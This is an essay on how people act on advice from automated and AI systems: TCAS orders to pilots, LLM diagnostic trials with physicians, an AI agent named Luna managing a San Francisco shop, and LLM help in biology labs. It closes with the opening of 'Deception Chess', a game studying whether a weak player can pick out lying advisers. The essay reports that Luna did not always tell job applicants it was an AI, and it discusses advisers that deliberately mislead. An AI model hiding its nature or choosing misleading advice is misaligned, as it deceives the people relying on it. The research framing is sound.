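Eurocontrol surveyed pilots to find the reasons for non-compliance, which Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate. The survey, described in *TCAS RA Survey*, received 3,800 responses from 90 countries and covered the five years to 2017. A significant number of pilots admitted that crews often don't follow the orders. Taking part was voluntary, and pilots may not remember or report their own mistakes accurately, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common each cause is.

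Pilots may disregard the computer's orders because they trust their eyes. According to FlightGlobal, the European Union's aviation safety agency warned that some manuals could be read as letting crews disregard an order if they think they can see the other aircraft. This would explain poor compliance at low altitudes, where aircraft close more slowly and are easier to spot. But compliance was also poor above about 29,000 feet, where, by the first method, pilots followed only 4 of 28 orders to climb.

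Pilots may also have learned that many orders are unnecessary. TCAS predicts a collision from the aircraft's current path, without accounting for the altitude at which the crew plan to level off. If one aircraft is climbing fast towards 35,000 feet and another is cruising at 36,000, TCAS may order the first to level off even though its crew were about to do so. Level-off orders made up 65% of the orders in the study. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often delay their response to these orders until they reach the altitude the controller assigned.

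In such a case the pilot has information that TCAS lacks, but only about one aircraft's plan. The other crew may have misheard their altitude or be about to manoeuvre on an order of their own. In 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an order, so the pilot often can't count on the other crew to move away.

Airbus has tried to reduce these unnecessary orders by changing how its aircraft approach their assigned altitude. When a "traffic" warning comes near the end of a climb or descent, the autopilot reduces the aircraft's vertical speed earlier than usual. TCAS then predicts a safer path and may not need to issue an order.

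### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus's other remedy is to connect TCAS to the autopilot. The function arms at the first warning and engages when TCAS orders a manoeuvre. The autopilot then climbs or descends 200 feet per minute faster than the minimum rate TCAS requires, and heads back towards the original altitude once the danger has passed. The crew can monitor the autopilot, fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on their displays, or switch to the standard manual procedure at any time.

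The SESAR Joint Undertaking simulated what would happen if all aircraft with TCAS had this function. It measured safety by the risk of a collision or near-collision with TCAS, as a percentage of the risk without it. The comparison case assumed that 20% of pilots ignored their orders and the rest responded perfectly after five seconds, which left 32.3% of the original risk. With the autopilot accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the results were:

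| Autopilot's delay | Crews who ignored orders still do | All aircraft follow orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 seconds | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 seconds | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 seconds | 38.6% | 22.9% |

An autopilot that responds after four seconds cuts the remaining risk from 32.3% to 30.9% through its faster response alone. If every aircraft also follows its orders, the risk falls to 12.5%, so better compliance accounts for more than nine tenths of the total gain. A slow autopilot can be worse than manual flight if the crews who ignored orders continue to do so. With a seven-second delay, the risk rises to 38.6%, partly because the delay also affects later orders to speed up or reverse the manoeuvre. The SESAR Joint Undertaking therefore recommended a delay of four seconds or less.

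The last column of the table assumes that crews who would not have followed an order by hand will let the autopilot follow it. Evidence from Airbus suggests that many would. In more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of the encounters in which TCAS gave an order. In the other 9%, some crews may have followed the order by hand. This evidence is weaker than the radar study because Airbus sells the autopilot function and doesn't say how many orders the figure covers. The figure also doesn't show how often the same crews would have followed orders without the function.

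With the automatic function, the aircraft follows a TCAS order unless the pilot acts to override it, whereas in manual flight the crew has to act to follow it. A crew using the function will therefore usually end up following the advice even when they are surprised, confused or busy talking to a controller.

A faster response also lets the computer give better advice. TCAS must issue its orders early enough for a person to react, when it is harder to tell whether the aircraft will come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking tested a version that waited three seconds longer before issuing an order, with an autopilot that responded in two seconds instead of a pilot's five. This version still reduced the risk by about 60% compared with manual flight, and it avoided some of the unnecessary orders to aircraft that were about to level off. Waiting could make an encounter more dangerous if the other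 aircraft changed course at the wrong moment. In one rare example, the later order left the aircraft 50 feet apart instead of 1,200.

Responding to TCAS is unusually well suited to automation. A pilot adds several seconds to a manoeuvre that has to begin within about half a minute of a possible collision, and has little time to find a good reason to refuse. The manoeuvre is only a change in vertical speed, which an autopilot can make more reliably than a surprised pilot. With the autopilot connected, TCAS in effect acts as an agent during the encounter, and the crew supervise it and can disconnect it.

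That power is useful if the crew notice something TCAS has missed, but they would have only seconds to do so. They still need to know how to follow an order by hand, because the equipment can fail and, when Airbus published its article, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function activated. Airbus therefore recommends that crews practise both procedures, and the training programmes it cites call for TCAS practice at least once every three years. Pilots whose autopilot usually follows the orders will get even less experience of doing it themselves.

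## Doctors advised by a stronger diagnostician

TCAS gives a pilot a short order and a few seconds to obey it. A doctor who consults a language model gets several paragraphs of reasoning and usually has minutes or longer to consider them. The doctor also knows enough medicine to disagree and is responsible for what happens to the patient. Even so, doctors in a well-known early trial got very little of the benefit of good advice.

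### A trial from 2023

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023 and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, while the others had only the usual sources.

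For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, its median score was 92%.

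Physicians with access to GPT-4 therefore gained about 2 of the 18 points that separated unaided physicians from the model. In terms of the adherence level θ, they did as well as someone who copied the model's answer one time in nine and otherwise ignored it. (Real physicians don't choose at random, so this measures how much of the benefit they kept, not how often they agreed with the model.)

The trial could not show why. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts were the cause, because GPT-4's answers depend heavily on how the user asks. The researchers' prompt contained the whole case and every question, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts and could type what they liked. A physician who asks only what causes a lacy purple rash will get a list of causes, but no opinion on the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical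 reasoning, says physicians may instead have held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. It adds that nobody tested any of the three explanations.

Physicians who already used such models more than once a month gained 5 points, and the rest gained nothing. That would fit the explanation about prompts, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

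### Changing how doctors and the AI work together

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians but changed the procedure. A facilitator showed everyone how to paste the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which was instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first, pasted in their answers and then decided what to revise.

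Two other trials provide context for the results. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases about how to manage a patient, questions that often have no single right answer. A trial by McDuff and colleagues, summarised in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), asked 20 physicians to list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The last column of the table shows the gain from using the AI divided by the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone.

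| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett, physician answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Management of patients | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, list of ten diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

Physicians with AI never outscored the AI alone, as is usual in experiments where the AI is the stronger partner. But the share of the gap they closed varied widely, so the 11% in Goh's trial doesn't hold for doctors in general.

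It is harder to say which change made the difference. Everett's physicians gave the model the full case and received a structured comparison, and they were more used to AI. Of the 70, 6 had never used it, compared with 5 of the 25 physicians given GPT-4 in the earlier trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, cautions that the good result in the management trial could come from the kind of task or the scoring. GPT-4 was only 8 points better than the physicians at that task, so ignoring it would have lowered their scores little. OpenAI's later model o1 scored 89% on management reasoning, compared with 34% for physicians.

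Seeing the AI's view first seems to have helped most with decisions that would affect a patient. Physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive before a physician has settled on an answer, but that helps only as long as the AI is usually right.

### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

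Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2025 Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, the tool reviews it and returns a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red alert. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to change anything.

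*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians, 57 with an AI decision-support tool and 49 without it. Outside physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, reviewed 5,666 of the visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

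The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. They also judged only what the clinician had written, and the tool encouraged fuller notes. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff helped write it.

A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have prevented a few failures per thousand patients, or none. But experts who reviewed a sample of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans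 of clinicians with the tool more highly.

### The capability gap in 2026

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents discuss a case, question a simulated patient and order tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO was correct 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%.

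UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal. It also reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt reached 78.9% on the same cases. Elaborate prompting may therefore matter less than it did in 2023, provided the model can get the facts it needs.

The study compares the AI with physicians but does not test advice, because no physician saw the AI's conclusions before answering. The earlier trials give only a rough idea of what would happen if they did. Physicians who closed 11% of the gap would reach about 41% on the hard cases, and those who closed 83% would reach about 75%. The procedure could then matter almost as much as whether physicians have the AI at all.

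### Facts that never reach the adviser

Picking out the relevant facts is one of the main difficulties of giving medical advice, and in written cases a clinician has already done it. In a real clinic, the AI has only the information someone enters. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports from the Penda study and found that the tool could not have helped in three of them, because the clinician had not recorded the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

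An alert can also prompt the clinician to collect the missing fact. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits the tool, which could not hear the heartbeat itself, and says she would otherwise have missed the whoosh. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Facts can also reach the tool too late. Penda first considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. So Penda made the tool run earlier and coached clinicians to type during the visit.

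Everett and colleagues found that telling the AI too much can also do harm. When physicians pasted in their own answers with the case, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with only 3% of cases when it had not seen a physician's answers. A doctor who shares their own diagnoses may therefore not get an independent second opinion.

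### Good advice that clinicians reject

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% for clinicians who saw the alerts, about the same as for those who couldn't see them because the tool ran silently in the background.

Penda's managers thought most of the alerts were sound, so they set out to change this. They made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. Many were surprised by their figures. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

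Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. The share of visits in which at least one section was red on the tool's first review fell from 45% to 35%. Their skills seem to have improved, at least in the areas the tool checks, but relying heavily on such tools could weaken those skills in the long run.

An unresolved alert doesn't always mean the clinician rejected the advice. One infant in the Penda study arrived with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level, and later died. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

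Agweyu and colleagues looked more directly at what clinicians did with the advice, in a trial where nobody pressed them to follow it. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 alerts rated neutral or worse, clinicians still rejected sound advice in the other 150 cases.

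The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 232 decisions were outright rejections, so at least 484 of the unjustified ones came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Most of these clinicians had probably done part of what the alert recommended but left out something important. Simply counting who obeyed would miss much of the problem, as it would with pilots who climb too slowly.

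### Bad advice that clinicians accept

A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong answer does no worse than the AI would have done alone, but may do worse than they would have without its advice. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to assess 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

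| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Of the 40 suggestions, 28 were right and 12 were wrong, so someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the very experienced ones scored about the same. Even when the suggestion was right, both groups gave a wrong answer about a fifth of the time. The same people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, so making them more trusting or more sceptical in general would have reduced one mistake and increased the other.

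Experience helped but fell far short of solving the problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small study of text-based breast-imaging cases, found that training had a much stronger protective effect.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that an adviser's explanations do not reliably help doctors spot its mistakes and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. It also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. In one simulation with 223 health professionals, correct advice helped greatly, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without advice.

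Natural errors are rarer than the planted ones, but they have the same effect. Among Everett's physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's view and fell in 12. (These experiments concern honest mistakes. An adviser that means to mislead can choose the errors a doctor is least likely to notice.)

### Disagreement as a safeguard

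Doctors can reasonably reply that sometimes only their disagreement prevents a dangerous mistake. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 language models on real requests for specialist advice, in which the worst-performing model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. The doctor may also know something the AI has missed. One Penda clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting up everything they swallowed.

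Whether a doctor's veto helps on balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the share of its recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the doctor catches and corrects, and r the share of correct recommendations that the doctor wrongly rejects. Suppose an uncaught error does H times as much harm as the loss of a correct recommendation. The veto helps if

e × c × H > (1 − e) × r

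For the very experienced radiologists, c was about 0.46 and r about 0.18. With those values, the veto is worth having under these conditions:

| AI's error rate | How much worse an uncaught error must be |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 times |
| 5% | 7 times |
| 1% | 39 times |

A ratio of 7 is plausible in medicine, where a wrong drug can kill and many correct suggestions make little difference. A ratio of 39 is plausible for some decisions but not for most. The case for a veto therefore weakens as the AI improves, as it did with chess engines. But the values of c and r come from one experiment, and doctors might behave differently with an adviser that rarely errs. They might reject less of its good advice, but they might also stop looking for mistakes.

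Doctors who disagree with the AI can repeat a measurement, order another test or ask a colleague before deciding whether to follow its advice. This usually takes some time and money, but it can prevent a wrong treatment. Most medical decisions can wait that long, unlike a pilot's response to a TCAS order. Disagreement is most informative when the doctor and the AI have reached their views separately, so the doctor should write down a diagnosis before reading the AI's, and the software should withhold the doctor's diagnosis from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

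## People carrying out an AI's instructions in a shop and a laboratory

Shop assistants and laboratory workers have to carry out an AI's instructions with their hands, whereas a doctor can often follow its advice by typing a different prescription. An instruction such as "restock the shelves" leaves most of the details to the worker. An AI agent in San Francisco has been giving people such instructions since April 2026, and two experiments in 2025 measured what people achieved in the laboratory with help from language models.

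### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market sells candles, books, games and snacks in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages the shop. It belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit.

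Luna did much of the preparation by computer and phone. It found painters on Yelp, told them by phone what to do, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. To find staff, it advertised online and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, though it told one who remarked that the camera was off.

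AI agents can also hire people for physical errands through the website RentAHuman. Measuring how often people on such a site have carried out an AI's instructions would require counting completed tasks, because registrations show only how many people are willing to work for an AI.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days after the opening, lists the agent's tools: a bank account, stock and sales records, email, Slack messaging, a phone system and the shop's website. Luna could not move furniture or put anything on a shelf. According to the post, Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turned to the people it called "the Board" when a tool broke. The post is weak evidence of who decided what, because it is Luna's own account, written in reply to sceptics.

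The clerks earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). They open the shop, watch for theft, restock the shelves and greet customers. Luna sends them tasks over Slack, asks them for photos of the shop and can look through the security cameras. This follows the loop of observing, advising and acting, but Luna places orders and makes payments itself and needs the clerks only for physical work. Unlike a typical adviser, it also has a manager's authority over them.

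### Mistaken orders and ignored ones

Luna has made many mistakes. It kept ordering candles, in every size and scent. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the work schedule closed the shop for several days.

By August the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. The shop was losing nearly $7,800 a month, slightly more than its rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. A new shop may lose money under any manager, but a good human manager would probably have avoided the closures and the surplus candles. Andon Market can therefore show whether people carry out an AI's instructions, but not what they would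 gain by following an AI that manages better than they do.

The clerks carry out some instructions and ignore others. When Luna tells Felix, one of the first people it hired, to check something in the back room, he sometimes doesn't, because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover built into the floor, mistaking it for a loose coaster. Felix calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off, but also says "It's almost like I'm running the store".

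Even if someone had recorded every instruction, we would learn little about these clerks from their level of adherence, because some of the instructions were impossible to carry out and ignoring others was probably better for the shop.

Staff have caught similar errors at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs has put under an AI manager called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Mona either lacked or didn't use what the baristas knew about the kitchen, and was corrected only when somebody refused.

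### The first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believes this was the first time an AI manager had fired a human employee.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and continued lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. But Luna did not apply the policy. When the worker said they would arrive at 10:45, it replied that this was fine and urged them not to rush. They clocked in at 11:08.

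Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the staff handbook. Having found it, Luna proposed a verbal warning, because it had no record of any earlier formal step. Andon Labs told it that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place, and Luna then recommended dismissal. (Reports disagree about the history. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had been issuing warnings and arranging training for months.)

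Luna advised dismissing the worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the advice and carried it out. The company chose when to ask Luna, and a fact it supplied changed the advice from a warning to a dismissal. The case provides little evidence of what Luna would have done without help, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thinks a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner.

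Newer models did not clearly solve the problem. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. In July, when it ran on Claude Fable 5, Luna recorded "no issue" after an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

Luna could also be strict. When the worker it later dismissed messaged about leaving mid-shift, Luna ordered them to stay or turn round at once, because nobody else was working that day. Luna reported to Andon Labs that the front-door camera showed an empty shop with the door open. An AI manager can use a camera to see that workers aren't following its instructions, but it can't physically make them stay.

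### Legal authority and protection

Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as promising that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then adding "For now." If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the worker's pay.

Andon Labs also limits what Luna can do with the business. Moneywise reports that the company signed the lease and that its staff approve significant purchases. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff if Luna breaks a rule. They can then step in over Slack, and Petersson says they would overrule any illegal or unethical decision.

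These safeguards make it easier to follow Luna's instructions. A clerk who follows a bad instruction still gets paid, and one who thinks an instruction is unlawful can appeal to a human employer. People might behave differently if their wages depended on the AI's approval.

### The reverse centaur

The writer Cory Doctorow uses the word "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists, such as someone riding a bicycle or wearing a hearing aid. Boing Boing's *Cory Doctorow's "Reverse Centaur" book* quotes his definition of a reverse centaur as "a person who has been conscripted to assist a machine." Publishers Weekly's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* gives the example of an assembly-line worker.

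Felix and the other clerks are reverse centaurs in the sense that a machine makes the decisions and they do the physical work. But Doctorow also uses the term to criticize how employers treat such workers. The publisher's description of his book, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), mentions drivers who must deliver all day without stopping and warehouse workers who get no breaks for food or the toilet. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), a clerk at Andon Market called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and said Luna was barely there as a manager. The clerk was more worried that the shop was losing money.

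Clerks can follow Luna's instructions without knowing its plan. Putting soap beside the till has the same effect on sales whether or not the clerk knows the reason. The clerk doesn't need to share Luna's goal of making a profit either, since a wage is enough motivation to do the job. Most shops with human managers work the same way.

Understanding the purpose matters when an instruction is wrong or leaves something out. A clerk who knows that Luna wants a tidy floor can see that removing an electrical cover would not help. Someone who knew only the instruction might fetch a screwdriver. (If an adviser divides a plan among many people, perhaps none of them will know enough to catch such a mistake.)

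### Trained scientists and a model's protocol

Laboratory work demands more manual skill than shop work, and small differences in technique can ruin the result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment OpenAI ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, in which trained scientists carried out a language model's instructions. The task was to improve a standard procedure for cloning DNA, which means joining pieces of DNA and putting the result into bacteria that copy it. The measure of success was the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA.

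For one part of the procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants at a time. The scientists carried them out, measured the results and gave the best ones back to the model, which proposed the next batch. After five rounds they had tried 44 variants. For another part, GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round. The prompts stayed the same throughout, and apart from clarifying questions, the scientists contributed no ideas, though they postponed variants that needed supplies the laboratory lacked.

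The best variant of the first part increased the number of correct clones 2.6-fold, the best variant of the second increased it 36-fold, and the two together increased it 79-fold. The larger gain came from handling the cells in a way that scientists generally avoid because they consider the cells fragile. Scientists who made only the changes that seemed sensible to them might well have left it out, much as many Go players would have refused to play AlphaGo's move 37.

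The scientists measured each variant only once in the first tests, so they retested the eight best variants from the five rounds to check which gains were real. Many did less well than before, probably because some had scored high by chance the first time. The final figures are more reliable because they come from three independent experiments.

OpenAI was testing its own model, and the study had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the procedure without GPT-5. We therefore can't tell how much better the model's ideas were than theirs would have been. OpenAI also says the improvements are specific to its set-up. But the experiment shows that trained people can carry out an unfamiliar protocol from a model well enough to get a large improvement.

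### Novices at the bench

In a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested people without that training. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

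All participants could search the web and watch videos. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the results came in, the researchers and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had both expected the models to help a great deal:

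| Share completing the core tasks | Web only | Web and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so people with the models could have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as people without them to about 2.6 times as likely.

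Other measures suggest a modest benefit. At the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

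After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose to combine all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that the language models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in the trial decided what to ask and how much of the answer to use, so it did not test faithful following. A failure could come from a poor question, a wrong answer or poor lab work. On the DNA assembly task, for example, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so someone who followed that advice exactly would have failed too. Someone with training might have noticed the mistakes. Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers could make this comparison.

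Manual skill alone therefore can't explain the contrast with OpenAI's scientists. The scientists were improving a procedure they could already perform, and after each round they learned how well the last suggestions worked. The novices had to find out everything, including what to ask. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these errors.

### Skill that instructions leave out

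Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions do not convey. Biologists need it to keep a sample free of contamination while they work, or to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. A novice can read in a protocol that both are needed, but may still not know how either should look or feel.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text. But growing cells was supposed to be hard because biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the novices managed it with only the web and repeated practice. The models also seem to have helped more with growing cells than with choosing the right DNA fragments, which takes little manual skill. Lack of tacit knowledge was therefore only one reason novices failed.

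A robot in OpenAI's experiment shows more directly what a protocol leaves out. A language model translated a written protocol into movements, and the robot carried out the same procedures as human researchers. The new method beat the standard one by 2.13 times when the robot did the work, close to the 2.39 times the researchers measured. But with either method, the robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the researchers did. OpenAI lists imprecise handling of liquids, poorly calibrated temperatures and the finer points of manual technique as likely areas for improvement. The first two are ordinary engineering problems, so tacit knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

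An adviser that can watch the operator might make up for some missing skill by correcting mistakes as they happen, but there is little evidence on this. About 60% of the trial participants with language models uploaded photos for analysis, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who were struggling may have sent more photos, which would hide a benefit. A photo also shows only the result of a movement, and neither experiment tested continuous video with spoken advice.

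Live correction should work best when a mistake is visible and the operator can still undo it. A camera could show that someone is holding a tool at the wrong angle, and a spoken instruction would leave their hands free to adjust it. Live correction would help much less with a movement that takes half a second, or one that depends on how hard the person presses. Some mistakes, such as contamination, may not show until the next day. The adviser also has to interpret the picture correctly, and Luna's trouble with the electrical cover shows that this can be difficult even with a clear view.

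Advice is easier to carry out when the operator already has the skill and only needs to know when to use it. The clinical officer in Nairobi who found an infant's heart murmur already knew how to listen to a heart, so the AI only had to prompt her to do it. An operator without the skill can practise, as the novices did, if there are weeks to spare. Otherwise the adviser can look for someone who has the skill, as Luna did when it chose people with retail experience over physics students.

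## Choosing between honest and lying advisers

The pilots, doctors and shop clerks in the earlier cases could assume that bad advice was an honest mistake. In 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, ran chess games in which two of the player's three advisers secretly tried to make the player lose.

The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on those risks. Some people hope that AI systems will work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether humans could use such help when they can't tell if the answers are right. A forum member who writes as Zane turned the question into a game, Deception Chess, with these roles:

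- The player is the weakest participant and makes the final choice of every move.
- The opponent would normally beat the player but lose to any of the advisers.
- Three advisers recommend moves and explain their reasons. One is honest and two are liars. The player isn't told which is which.

The player would probably lose alone but win by playing the honest adviser's moves, so the game tests whether the player can pick out good advice. Zane did not want the advisers to use chess engines, because they would then repeat moves without understanding the reasons for them. Zane also ruled out having the advisers play whole practice games to show whose moves won, because the player represents people choosing between experts' plans for a powerful AI, and those people could not try each plan on another planet first.

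### The first game

Zane describes the first game in *Deception Chess*. The player, Alex, had a strength of very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the three advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam and Aphyer were the liars. The opponent was Komodo 12, a program on Chess.com that Zane puts at 1200 to 1300. After each move, Alex sent a screenshot to a shared chat, where all three advisers argued. They had three hours and used about two and a half.

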